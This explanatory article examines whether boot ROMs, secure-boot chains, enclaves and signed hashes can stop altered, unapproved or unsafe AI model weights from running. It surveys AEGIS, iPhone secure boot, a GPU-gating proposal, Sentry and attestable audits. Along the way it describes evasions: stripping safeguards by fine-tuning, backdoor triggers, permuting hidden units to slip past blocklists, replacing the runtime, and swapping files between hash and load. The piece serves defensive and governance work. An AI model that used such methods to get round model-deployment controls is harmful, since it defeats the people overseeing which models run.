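# Can a boot ROM enforce safety checks on AI models that are loaded as data?

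## Boot ROMs, chains of trust and model weights

A boot ROM is a small read-only memory that holds the first program a processor runs after power-on. In the strict sense of the term, the manufacturer fixes the contents when it makes the chip and nobody can change them afterwards, but people also use the name loosely for flash chips that an owner can rewrite. The program, called the first-stage loader, finds the next program, copies it into memory and starts it. In phones, games consoles and many servers, the loader first checks the next program for an approved signature and stops the boot if there isn't one.

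Could the same arrangement keep an altered, unapproved or dangerous AI model from starting? A model is mostly a very large file of numbers, which an ordinary program reads. One view is that a loader can handle that file like any other software. A more cautious view is that the loader can establish which file it has, but not how the model will behave. Sceptics can reject the comparison altogether, because the processor never runs those numbers as a program. The answer depends largely on how machines start, a job boot ROMs did for decades before they had any role in security.

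### Loading the first program

A processor runs instructions from memory, but main memory holds no software at power-on. Copying a program there from a tape or a disk itself requires a program, so the machine must already have one before it can load any others. Engineers in the 1950s named this process of loading the first software after the phrase about pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps, and "boot" is the short form.

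EDSAC, which ran its first calculation at Cambridge University in May 1949, started from instructions wired into its hardware. According to Clemson University's *EDSAC*, these "initial orders" were 31 instructions on uniselectors, stepping switches that served as a mechanical read-only memory. David Wheeler, then a research student, devised them. They occupied memory locations 0 to 30, read a program from paper tape into location 31 and upwards, converted its symbolic notation to binary as they read it, and started it running. By the end of 1949, Wheeler had replaced them with 41 instructions that could also place subroutines end to end in memory.

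IBM's 701, a commercial computer from 1952, had a Load button instead. When the operator pressed it, the hardware read a single 36-bit word from a punched card, a tape or a magnetic drum, and the processor executed the left half of that word as an instruction. That instruction usually fetched more words, which formed a small loader that then fetched the real program. Almost all of the first program therefore came from the card, tape or drum rather than from the machine itself.

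Many minicomputers of the 1960s lacked even that much hardware, so the operator had to enter the first program by hand. *Read-In-Mode Loader* (1965), from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the leading maker, describes the procedure for the PDP-8. The operator set a row of switches to a memory address and pressed LOAD ADDRESS, then set the switches to each instruction in turn and pressed DEPOSIT, until all 17 words were in memory. This program could read only one tape format, which was twice as long as the ordinary binary format. DEC suggested using it just once per start, to read in a better loader that then read everything else.

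These machines had magnetic-core memory, which keeps its contents with the power off, so a loader could stay in place from one day to the next. But a bug that sent a program into a loop might overwrite all of memory, including the loader. In *Front panel switches*, a post to a mailing list on old computers, Elson (2016) recalled that a crash generally wiped everything on the PDP-5, which shared the PDP-8's instruction set. He and the other users held contests to re-enter the loader by heart, and he thought some people took less than 15 seconds.

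In 1971 DEC brought out a card for its newer PDP-11 that made the skill unnecessary. The card held 32 words of 16 bits each, 64 bytes in all, in a grid of 512 diodes. A diode in place stood for a 1, and whoever programmed the card cut out a diode wherever the program needed a 0. Customers could buy it blank, or with a loader for paper tape, punched cards or disks already in the diodes. The manual, DEC's *BM792 read-only-memory and MR11-DB bootstrap loader* (1975), sets out what the paper-tape version did:

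1. It worked out which tape reader was available.
2. It measured the machine's memory.
3. It stored the reader's address where the next program would look for it.
4. It copied that program in from the tape.
5. It jumped to the program, at the place the tape specified.

The jump was unconditional, so the machine ran whatever program was on the tape. The disk version tested for read errors and started again if it found any, but a malicious program that read in cleanly would have passed. The diode card ensured that the first program was always there and that no bug could erase it. It did not check whether the program it loaded could be trusted, and an operator who had just threaded the tape by hand had little need for such a check.

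### From loading to checking

Loaders of that era often included a checksum. The loader added up the bytes it had read and compared the total with a number on the tape. This detected errors caused by dirt or torn paper, but not deliberate changes, because an attacker could alter the program and then adjust a few spare bytes until the total matched.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, perhaps 32 bytes, called a hash. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash unpredictably, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A machine that holds the correct hash of a program can therefore detect an altered copy by hashing the file it receives and comparing the two values.

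But a stored hash matches only one version of a file, so it no longer works once the software is updated. Digital signatures solve this problem. The publisher uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the hash of each new release, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that hash. The machine needs only the public key, which doesn't have to be secret as long as an attacker can't replace it. Read-only memory therefore gained a second use, which was to protect the public key from being overwritten. Some chips do this by burning a hash of the key into one-time fuses.

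In *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996) applied these tools to the ordinary IBM PC in a design called AEGIS. They were surprised that people had worked so hard on secure operating systems and so little on the programs that start them. Bennet Yee had earlier proposed putting a separate cryptographic processor in charge of start-up, but that would have meant redesigning most computers. The AEGIS team wanted a design that would run on commodity hardware with minimal changes.

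They divided the machine into levels. Level 0 is a small section of trusted code, together with signatures, public-key certificates and recovery code. Above it come the rest of the BIOS (the PC's built-in start-up software) at level 1, the expansion cards at level 2, the boot block that loads the operating system at level 3, the operating system at level 4, and user programs and network hosts at level 5. In a conventional PC each level simply jumped to the next. In AEGIS the jump depends on a check, and the whole scheme fits in two lines:

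I(0) = True

I(i+1) = I(i) AND V(L(i+1))

Here L(i+1) is the code at the next level up, V is the verification function, which hashes that code and compares the result with the one in its stored signature, and I(i) is true if level i has integrity. To see what the rule does, unfold it for the operating system. I(4) is true only if the checks on levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 all came out true. A single failure anywhere makes every level above it untrustworthy, however well those levels would have done on their own checks. The succession of programs, each verifying the next before it hands over control, is a chain of trust, and a start-up process that will not run a stage that fails is secure boot. (A gentler relative, measured boot, only records each hash, and attestation is a signed report of the record.)

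The first line, I(0), is true by assumption, so level 0 is the root of trust, and every later check depends on its correctness. The designers explicitly assumed that an adversary cannot or will not replace the motherboard, the processor or the trusted part of the BIOS. They also assumed that a certificate authority exists to tie public keys to identities, and that a trusted source, either a ROM card in the machine or a computer on the network, can supply clean copies of damaged parts.

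Real PCs did not quite fit the rule, because an expansion card returned control to the BIOS after running its own start-up code instead of passing control to the next level. In the conference version, which Arbaugh, Farber and Smith published in 1997 under the same title, the BIOS checks every card at level 2 and then also checks the boot block at level 3, a job that the ideal rule would give to the cards. Even so, a component that has already been verified performs each check.

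The designers of AEGIS considered three responses to a failed check. The machine can issue a warning and carry on, at the risk of running corrupt or malicious code. It can refuse to run the component, which is safe but lets an attacker easily disable the machine by damaging one file. Or it can fetch a verified copy from the trusted source and then continue. The designers thought the first two unacceptable for important network equipment, so they built AEGIS around recovery. Recovery can also fail, and *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process*, a follow-up by Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues (1997), leaves that case to the user's policy. If the machine has tried several times and cannot reach the trusted source, one owner may choose to run in a limited way and another to halt.

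These checks take little time. The prototype was unfinished, so the designers estimated the delay from published benchmarks for a 90 MHz Pentium, which could hash about 13 million bytes a second and check a signature in 0.0086 seconds. They estimated that verifying a 128-kilobyte BIOS, three expansion cards, the boot blocks and a 1,352-kilobyte operating system kernel would take 0.1665 seconds, more than two-thirds of it for the kernel. Hashing time grows in proportion to file size, which was not a problem when the largest file was a little over a megabyte.

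### The iPhone as a modern case

Apple's phones follow the same plan, with the root of trust in silicon. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the main processor first runs code from the boot ROM, which Apple writes during chip fabrication and trusts implicitly. The ROM contains the public key of Apple's root certificate authority and uses it to verify that Apple has signed iBoot, the next program, before letting it load. After finishing its own tasks, iBoot verifies and runs the kernel, the core of the operating system. Phones with an A9 or earlier processor also run a low-level bootloader between the ROM and iBoot.

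If a stage fails to load or verify, the phone enters one of two repair modes, depending on where the failure occurred. In either mode, the owner must connect it to a computer by USB and restore it to factory settings. AEGIS also follows refusal with recovery, but it fetches what it needs over the network automatically.

Other processors in the phone also have their own chains of trust. The Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards keys and user data, checks that its software carries Apple's signature, and on models with a cellular connection, the modem subsystem verifies its software too. The main processor's chain ends at the kernel, and the running operating system checks apps later.

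Only Apple holds the private key, so only Apple can approve code. The ROM cannot be changed, so a mistake in it can be fixed only by replacing the chip.

### From power-on to a model's first output

A neural network is a calculation whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights (or parameters), which are learned during training. The developer then saves the weights in a file, and that file is most of what people mean when they talk about downloading, stealing or releasing a model. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 140 gigabytes. The steps that a processor follows to run the model are in the inference runtime, not in the weights file. The runtime is an ordinary program that reads the weights and an input and computes the output. For large models, it sends most of the arithmetic to an accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processor (GPU) that can do huge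 numbers of multiplications at once.

When someone switches on a server that has an accelerator, the main processor runs its first-stage loader, which checks and starts the next stage of firmware. That stage starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system kernel. Meanwhile, the accelerator loads its own firmware, often with its own signature check, much as the iPhone's Secure Enclave does. The kernel loads a driver so that programs can use the accelerator. The machine has now finished booting, but it has not yet loaded a model.

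Then an operator or a script starts the runtime. The runtime opens a weights file on a local disk or across a network, reads a description of how the numbers fit together, and copies them into the accelerator's memory, which can take from seconds to many minutes. The model then does nothing until a user sends some text. The runtime converts the text into numbers, and the accelerator combines these with the weights, layer by layer, to produce a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. The runtime picks one as the model's first output. By then, the boot ROM's program may have finished running minutes or months earlier. The runtime can later drop these weights and load a different model's without any restart.

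So a boot ROM on a machine like this never meets the weights. For it to have any say, the chain has to grow. The kernel would verify the runtime, and the runtime would verify the weights before using them, with each check resting on the one below, all the way down to the ROM. Arbaugh and his co-authors had room for part of this, since user programs sit at their level 5 and they expected that the chain could extend to application software. The weights would need one more term in the rule:

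I(weights) = I(runtime) AND V(weights)

Mathematically, V can check model weights as well as code, because it takes a string of bytes and a hash function processes instructions and numbers the same way. AEGIS came close to such a case. Intel had disclosed that the start-up process could update the microcode (the low-level control code inside the processor) of its Pentium Pro and Pentium II chips, and Arbaugh and colleagues included both the microcode and the BIOS code that installed it among the things their checks protected. However, the first part of their two-part definition of a guaranteed secure boot is that no code runs unless the system trusts it explicitly or has verified it beforehand. Verified code reads a weights file as data, so a runtime could read an unverified one without breaking the definition.

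Model weights also take longer to hash than boot code. At the speed of that 90 MHz Pentium, hashing 140 gigabytes would take about three hours. Current processors can hash a hundred times faster and finish in a couple of minutes. That delay is tolerable for a server that starts rarely, but a nuisance for one that swaps models all day.

### Altered, unapproved, unsafe

"Can a boot ROM enforce safety checks on a model?" runs together three questions that need separate answers.

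A model may be altered after its maker releases it, either because someone changes the file or because a disk corrupts it. To block such a model, the loader or the chain it starts would compare a fresh hash of the file with a recorded one. This check gives the same result for a single flipped bit that no user would notice as for thorough sabotage.

A signature check can block an unapproved model even if the file is unaltered and the model is harmless, because the file lacks a signature from whoever controls the key in the machine. AEGIS already treated operating systems this way. A new kernel would fail the check, whatever its merits, until someone installed a signature for it.

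Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether a model is unsafe, for example because it would help a user build a weapon or because it behaves well only until it sees a particular phrase. To block such a model, either the machine must test the weights themselves, or somebody must have judged the model beforehand so that the loader only enforces that judgement. Arbaugh and colleagues faced the same difficulty with ordinary programs. They wrote that the process for vetting components before signing them needed careful attention, and they postponed it until they had a full prototype. At a minimum, they expected to use tools that search program code for known kinds of flaw.

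## The case that a fixed loader can stop unapproved or altered models

The optimistic view is that a machine can reject an altered or unapproved model in the same way it can reject an unapproved kernel. Secure boot has never required a loader to analyze what the software does, and a hash works the same way on weights as on instructions.

The protection would also be just as strong. Changing one weight out of 70 billion changes the file's hash. An attacker needs the approver's private key to pass off an unapproved model as approved, and skill in machine learning doesn't help in getting that key. The check also works on models whose inner workings nobody can explain.

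A public key takes up very little room in the ROM. It can be as short as 32 bytes, and it lets a machine verify any number of approvals, including those for models trained after the factory made the chip. The list of approved models can therefore grow while the ROM stays the same for the life of the machine.

### A proposal to put the check in GPUs

The forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* applies the idea to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen what users ask for and watch for misuse across many requests, but it can't do that when the model runs on someone else's machine. Running the model still requires GPUs, which are scarce and come mostly from Nvidia, so the post proposes putting a safety check there. A GPU would load a model's tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold its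 weights) only if there was proof that the model met a safety standard.

The post's analogy is the certificate that a website presents to a browser when it uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. Independent authorities issue these certificates, and the post says they attest that a site handles its users' data safely by encrypting it. That overstates what the certificates show. They mainly show that whoever runs a site controls its domain name, and they let the browser set up an encrypted connection, so a fraudster can get one for a fraudulent shop.

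The post acknowledges that the same gap exists for models, since nobody has worked out how to determine conclusively that a model is safe. It therefore proposes checking a model's integrity, meaning whether it has been altered. If AI companies generally build some safeguards into the models they release, a GPU could accept the original releases and refuse versions that somebody has fine-tuned (trained further) for malicious purposes.

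Accepting only original releases has some merit as a substitute for testing a model's behaviour, because safeguards in published weights are easy to remove. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted roughly 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. He said current defences withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. A GPU that accepted only original releases would reject all 7,000 without testing how any of them behaved.

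The author would put the check in CUDA, the Nvidia software through which programs use its GPUs. CUDA's driver is closed-source, which makes it harder to modify, and new GPUs tend to work only with recent versions. Nvidia could therefore add the check to the next version, and owners of new hardware would have to take it. (An earlier post, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, also relied on signed drivers, to disable GPUs whose owners lacked a licence.)

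The first person to reply thought the chip itself would be a better place and cited Apple's processors. The commenter called Apple's technology remote attestation, although secure boot is what stops unsigned software on those processors. Nvidia already builds attestation into some GPUs, but the commenter relayed an expert's warning that few people have tested it, so it probably has a flaw that specialists could exploit with enough work. Apple's technology is many years old, and the commenter said nobody has published a jailbreak (a way around the restrictions) for a recent iPhone running recent software, even though doing so would bring fame.

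That record is good evidence that this kind of gate can withstand determined attackers. But it comes from a device for which one company designs the processor, writes the operating system and approves the apps, and few AI servers are like that.

The author answered that the technical side was the smaller worry. CUDA is closed to outsiders, so the author had built a detailed proof of concept on SEV-SNP instead, a feature of AMD's server processors that isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the computer. The author saw harder questions in economic incentives and agreement across the industry, starting with why Nvidia would limit what its own customers can run.

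### From the ROM to the weights

A check in a driver is only as good as whatever stops the owner from replacing the driver. This is where the boot ROM comes in. On a server with one accelerator, a complete chain would work like this:

1. At power-on, the boot ROM's program checks the signature on the firmware in flash memory before starting it.
2. The firmware checks the bootloader in the same way, and the bootloader checks the operating system kernel.
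3. The kernel checks the accelerator's driver before loading it. The accelerator meanwhile checks its own firmware, starting from its own ROM.
4. The kernel checks the inference runtime, and refuses to start any unapproved program that could use the accelerator.
5. The runtime hashes the weights file and looks for a valid signature on the result. If it finds none, it doesn't load the model.

The boot ROM's program finishes at step 1, so it affects step 5 only through the stages in between. In the notation of AEGIS, the 1990s secure-boot design for PCs, the rule for weights unfolds into a row of conditions, with the ROM's own integrity assumed:

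I(weights) = V(firmware) AND V(bootloader) AND V(kernel) AND V(driver) AND V(runtime) AND V(weights)

Each V in the formula establishes only that somebody approved a file, not that the program in it carries out the next check. Suppose a vendor has signed a general-purpose kernel that runs whatever its owner installs, as most server kernels do. The owner can then install a runtime with step 5 removed and load any weights, even though the ROM, firmware and bootloader have all worked correctly.

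For the chain to hold, the approver must sign only kernels that block unapproved runtimes, and only runtimes that block unapproved weights. An iPhone already works roughly like this, since its kernel won't run apps without an acceptable signature. A server that did the same would be much more closed than the machines researchers and companies are used to.

A shorter chain, in which the accelerator's ROM checks the accelerator's firmware and that firmware checks the weights, might avoid some of this because it would depend less on the main processor's software. But the accelerator receives its commands from the main processor. A commenter on *On TEEs for privacy preserving monitoring in AI governance* hopes every new cutting-edge GPU will one day have a regime like Apple's, and adds that the regime may have to control the GPU and its CPU together.

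A commercial service already provides the last links of the chain. Tinfoil runs open-weight models for customers who don't want anyone, including Tinfoil, to read their conversations. It relies on trusted execution environments, or enclaves. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that the hardware encrypts an enclave's memory and shields it from the host operating system, and that Nvidia's version can extend the enclave to a GPU. The hardware also hashes the software inside the enclave, so customers can verify what is running before they send anything.

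Tinfoil (2026) explains that a basic attestation report doesn't cover a model's weights, because the hardware measures what is present when the enclave starts and the weights are loaded from disk later. The company solved this by including the expected hash of the weights in what the hardware measures, along with kernel code that checks every read from the disk against that hash. A report that covers both is also evidence about the weights.

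Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* adds that the company publishes the expected hash in a public code repository and records each release's measurements in a public, append-only log. If the weights on the disk don't match the hash, the enclave rejects them. Tinfoil's system therefore shows that a start-up measurement can control which files the machine accepts later, which is most of what the optimistic view requires.

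Unlike a gate, the hardware will start an enclave configured for some other model. It will then correctly report a different hash, which the customer's software can reject. This protects a customer from a dishonest host, but it doesn't stop a host with no customers from running a forbidden model alone. Stopping that host would require a first boot stage that refuses to start any configuration without an approved signature, which is ordinary secure boot.

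### Size and hashing time

A practical objection is that models are far larger than boot ROMs. Microchip's *Boot ROM* describes a typical chip that reserves 64 kilobytes of read-only memory for the program that authenticates the software in flash. A 140-gigabyte model is about 2.1 million times as large as that memory.

A small boot ROM can hash a model much larger than itself because its program reads the file one piece at a time, updating a running value of a few dozen bytes and discarding each piece before reading the next. The same short program can hash a kilobyte or a terabyte. The ROM's size does limit how many approved models it can list. A 64-kilobyte ROM with nothing else in it would hold 2,048 hashes of 32 bytes each, and nobody could ever add another. The ROM should therefore hold a public key, and the list of approved models should be stored elsewhere.

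Time is the more serious cost. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, a paper from Purdue University, reported that hashing GPT2-XL on an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. GPT2-XL is a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and the file in their tests took up 8,623 megabytes. The throughput for the slowest function was therefore

8,623 MB ÷ 26 s ≈ 332 MB per second,

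and at that rate a 140-gigabyte model would take

140,000 MB ÷ 332 MB per second ≈ 422 seconds,

or about seven minutes. Other functions are faster. Current Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for SHA-256, the most widely used one. Two researchers at Intel Labs, Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimated that SHA-256 checks on 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes would take 50 to 100 hours. That works out at 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, so one 140-gigabyte model would need between 50 and 100 seconds.

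Operators who often switch between models, or who start extra copies when demand rises, would be strongly tempted to turn off a check that adds a delay of one to seven minutes. Gan and Ghodsi warned that slow hashing can leave users choosing between efficiency and security.

### Hash trees

Hashing is slow partly because the usual method processes the file block by block, and each step needs the result of the one before. A processor with thousands of small cores, such as a GPU, can't divide up that work.

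A hash tree, or Merkle tree, removes the dependency, so different cores can hash different blocks at the same time. If a file is cut into eight blocks, the program hashes each block separately, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash of its block and every hash above it, up to the root, so the root identifies the whole file just as an ordinary hash does.

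The tree also lets a machine check one block without reading the others. To verify the third of eight blocks, it needs the hash of the fourth block, the hash that covers the first and second, and the hash that covers the fifth to the eighth. With those three values, it can recompute the root and compare it with the expected one. The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the size of the file. A 140-gigabyte file cut into blocks of 8,192 bytes has about 17 million blocks and 25 levels of hashes above them, so checking any one block takes 25 extra hashes of 32 bytes each, or 800 bytes in all.

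Tinfoil's kernel uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that stores a hash tree alongside a read-only disk volume. According to Tinfoil, the enclave's configuration contains the hash tree's root, and dm-verity verifies each read from the disk. So the machine doesn't have to hash all 140 gigabytes before it starts loading the model.

The root of a hash tree differs from the plain hash of the same file and depends on the size and order of the blocks, so whoever signs a model and whoever checks it must build the tree in the same way. Standards for signing models exist partly to settle details like these.

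### Hashing on the accelerator

Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry software builds the tree on the GPU. It copies the model into GPU memory and hashes it there, with each GPU thread hashing one block of 8,192 bytes. This also suits newer systems that send weights straight from storage to the GPU, because the main processor never handles the file and so can't hash it.

PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, scatters a model's layers around GPU memory wherever there is space, which complicates hashing. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways around this. The first copies all the layers into one continuous stretch of memory and hashes it, which temporarily doubles the memory the model needs. The second builds a separate hash tree for each layer and then combines the roots. The third leaves the layers where they are and gives each thread a table showing where to find its block.

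The tests ran all three methods on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The baseline was a 64-core AMD processor running the hashing code that Sigstore, a widely used signing system, relies on. The third method was the fastest in most settings. It was 11 to 269 times as fast as the AMD processor, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. For that model, it needed 54 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 8,623 megabytes for the copying method. Signing the result took 8.94 milliseconds.

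Gains were smaller with SHA-256, because the ordinary processor has special instructions for it. Building a tree for each layer was slow on models with many layers. ResNet152, an image classifier with 932 layers, took longer with this method than VGG19, which has more than twice as many weights but only 38 layers.

If the 26-second figure for GPT2-XL is for SHA3, a 269-fold speedup cuts it to about a tenth of a second, or 89 gigabytes a second. A 140-gigabyte model would then take 1.6 seconds. This extrapolates from a file one-sixteenth the size, and a model that large would have to be spread over at least three such cards. Even so, 1.6 seconds is less than the 4.4 seconds needed to move the weights to a GPU over a current 32-gigabyte-a-second connection, so hashing time no longer looks like an obstacle if the hashing is done on the accelerator.

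Gan and Ghodsi assumed a user who wants to catch an attacker tampering with a model before it reaches GPU memory, perhaps at the hub that distributes it or on the user's disk. Sentry is a Python library that the user chooses to run. In the forum proposal, the user is the person to stop and would not call the library. Sentry's measurements show that step 5 can be fast, but the four steps below it are still needed to make that step compulsory.

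Spoczynski and Melara aim to connect the two. Their design also builds hash trees on the GPU, using code written for Intel's graphics chips, and is meant to run inside an enclave protected by TDX, Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the program loads and hashes it one chunk at a time, freeing the memory after each, then builds the tree from the results. When many models share the same base, it verifies the common parts once and reuses the result.

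Their evidence is weaker than Sentry's. They put the saving for a 100-gigabyte model at "minutes to seconds", which is too vague to compare with the Purdue benchmarks. They also mention a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean hashing more than 1,000 gigabytes a second. That is over ten times the speed implied by Sentry's best result. It could apply only to weights already in GPU memory, because they say the connection to the GPU carries 32 gigabytes a second.

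The capabilities that matter most for a boot ROM, hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification, are not yet available. Spoczynski and Melara list them as awaiting TDX Connect, an Intel extension that would bring the accelerator inside the protected area. Their sample PyTorch code also hashes the model file and then opens the file a second time to load it, so anyone who swapped the file between the two reads would get a different model past the check.

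### Allowlists and blocklists

Even a fast, compulsory check needs a policy on which models may run. The two obvious choices are an allowlist, which permits only the models on it, and a blocklist, which permits every model except those on it. A blocklist fails almost completely for neural networks, although it is far less intrusive and antivirus software has used lists of known bad files for decades. A very small network is enough to show why it fails.

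The network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units, which are the intermediate values between input and output:

h1 = max(0, 3a − b)

h2 = max(0, a + 2b)

output = 2·h1 + 5·h2

A file might store its weights in the order 3, −1, 1, 2, 2, 5. For a = 2 and b = 1, the first hidden unit is 5, the second is 4, and the output is 10 + 20 = 30.

If the two hidden units swap places in the file, and their output weights swap to match, the file becomes 1, 2, 3, −1, 5, 2. For the same inputs, the output is still 20 + 10 = 30. The output also stays the same for every other input, because two numbers have the same sum in either order. But the file's bytes are in a different order, so its hash is different.

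If the first file is on a blocklist, the second one passes. The person who made it needed no training data and no expensive hardware, only a short script. There are also plenty of further versions to be had. A layer with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 factorial possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits, and large models have many layers that are wider than that. (In a real model the new order can change how the computer rounds its sums, so the outputs may differ in their last digits. No user would notice.)

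The keeper of the blocklist could sort the units into a standard order before hashing. The attacker would then change the last decimal place of one weight. To catch that, the machine would have to recognise models that are similar to a forbidden one, which a hash can't do because it is designed to turn small differences into large ones. A blocklist of all 7,000 models in Casper's count would take up 224 kilobytes, but their makers could put 7,000 unlisted replacements online the same day.

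An allowlist stops the same trick without extra effort. The reordered file isn't on the list, so the machine won't load it, or any other reordering. The attacker would need a harmful model with the same hash as an approved one. With a 32-byte hash, finding one would mean trying about 2^256 files, which no computer will ever do.

A signature check works as an allowlist, since only signed models can pass. A blocklist can still be useful alongside it, to withdraw approval from a signed model that turns out to be dangerous. An attacker couldn't evade the blocklist by reordering that model's weights, because the altered version would not have a valid signature.

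### What an allowlist costs

The allowlist is effective because the loader refuses every file that isn't on it, but nearly all of those files are harmless. Fine-tuning an approved model on a hospital's records produces a file with a new hash. So does training it to write limericks, or quantising it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The loader must refuse all of these files until somebody approves them. It can't distinguish them from a version with its safeguards removed, because it checks only whether a file's hash is on the list.

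Many files would need approval. Spoczynski and Melara note that each round of fine-tuning or quantisation requires measuring and signing the model again, and they describe companies with thousands of variants in use. In their example of 10,000 variants, hashing takes at most 100 hours. If a human approver spent just ten minutes on each variant, which is not long to decide whether a model is dangerous, the approvals would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year.

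Approvers could reuse some of their work when a model is updated. Sentry can record a separate hash for every layer, so an approver could confirm which layers a fine-tune had left unchanged and concentrate on the rest. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a model without replacing it, could be approved separately, without reapproving the main file. Neither method shows how much a change affects the model's behaviour, and a small change can affect it a lot.

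Approval can depend on a waiting period rather than on a person inspecting each file. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal requirement that AI companies wait before using their new models internally. A company would send an auditor the hash of each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from some point in training) and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The post suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early. A loader could enforce the rule if the auditor signed each hash at the end of the wait.

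The waiting rule doesn't apply below a minimum level of capability. The GPU proposal makes a similar concession to researchers and hobbyists. It suggests checking only dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. That would exempt most harmless files, but a hash doesn't show how capable a model is, so the GPU can't tell a hobbyist's unlisted weak model from a modified copy of a powerful one. If it loads unlisted files on the assumption that they are weak, it is effectively using a blocklist.

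One solution is to approve the weak models as well, but that brings back most of the paperwork. Another is to use file size as a rough guide to power and require a signature only above some limit. The loader could apply that rule easily, and it would not affect small projects. But quantisation to four bits per weight shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to 35 gigabytes, usually with only a modest loss of ability. If the limit were 50 gigabytes, the GPU would run the quantised copy without a signature, even though it would block the unsigned original.

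## The case that a loader can certify only identity

An approver's signature lets a loader refuse every other file, but it gives no information about how the approved model behaves. Many people who build signing tools for models accept that a valid signature shows only who vouched for these exact bytes, and that any further assurance has to come from somewhere else. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM. According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, because those depend on its training and data.

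A bare hash proves even less than a signature. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a hash shows the bytes haven't changed since somebody recorded the hash, but not that they were ever the right bytes. A signature adds the name of someone who claims they were the right ones.

That person can be wrong. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had put a backdoor into network-management software from the company SolarWinds before the company signed it. Pearcy (2025) recalls in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that the malicious code went undetected for months, partly because its certificate was valid. Pearcy was writing for HiddenLayer, a security company that helped create the main standard for signing models. HiddenLayer also sells a scanner that searches models for malicious code, so it has an interest in customers wanting both. Even so, scanning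 and signing complement each other, because scanning examines what is in a file and signing shows that the scanned file is the one now in use.

### Test results and exact bytes

The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose an auditor finds that a model reliably refuses to help with weapons. A customer who later sends questions to a server can't see which file is producing the answers, so the auditor's report is little use unless somebody can show that the server is running the file the auditor tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) noted that even a developer who had trained a model to meet safety requirements had no way to prove that it had deployed that model and not another.

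Some providers have a financial reason to switch models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a company that advertises a model with 70 billion weights but answers with one that has 8 billion, which is much cheaper to run. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers the harder case where the provider substitutes a cheap model for only a small share of requests. Its method looks for statistical traces in the returned text and allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for honest providers. Comparing the model's hash with that of the advertised model would immediately show whether they matched, if the customer could be sure that the provider had hashed the model it was actually running.

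Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, a paper from Cambridge University, built a system that provides this assurance. It relies on enclaves, as Tinfoil's service does, and works like this:

1. The auditor sends test code and questions into an enclave in encrypted form, and the developer sends the weights.
2. The enclave hashes the model, the code and the questions, then runs the test and produces a single result.
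3. The hardware signs a statement that ties the three hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
4. When the developer later loads a model to serve customers, a new enclave hashes it and compares the hash with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops.

The fourth step is a simple comparison of the kind a loader can make, yet it enforces the outcome of a safety test.

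The prototype was slow because the enclaves Schnabl and colleagues used couldn't reach a GPU. It ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server. Newer hardware has removed most of that slowdown. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) produced similar signed records for testing, fine-tuning and quantisation on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The overhead was below 11% for common operations.

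The Cambridge results also show that testing one file can reveal little about a closely related one. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the full-precision model scored 58.9%. Some of that difference came from the full-precision model's longer context, which let it take in more text at once. Toxic replies were about equally common, at 2.4% and 2.6% respectively. An auditor who tested only one model and assumed the other would score the same would have been nearly right about toxicity but well off on knowledge, and could not have known in advance which result would carry over.

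### Quantised copies

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantised copy, often from a third party, so the developer's signature covers a file they never load. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied the 200 most-downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained usable files. None of the 198 recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to reproduce the files byte for byte.

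Whoever converts a model could sign the copy, but the signature would show only who made it. A dishonest converter can also produce a valid signature for a copy that contains a backdoor. To establish that a copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the conversion from the original and compare the hashes.

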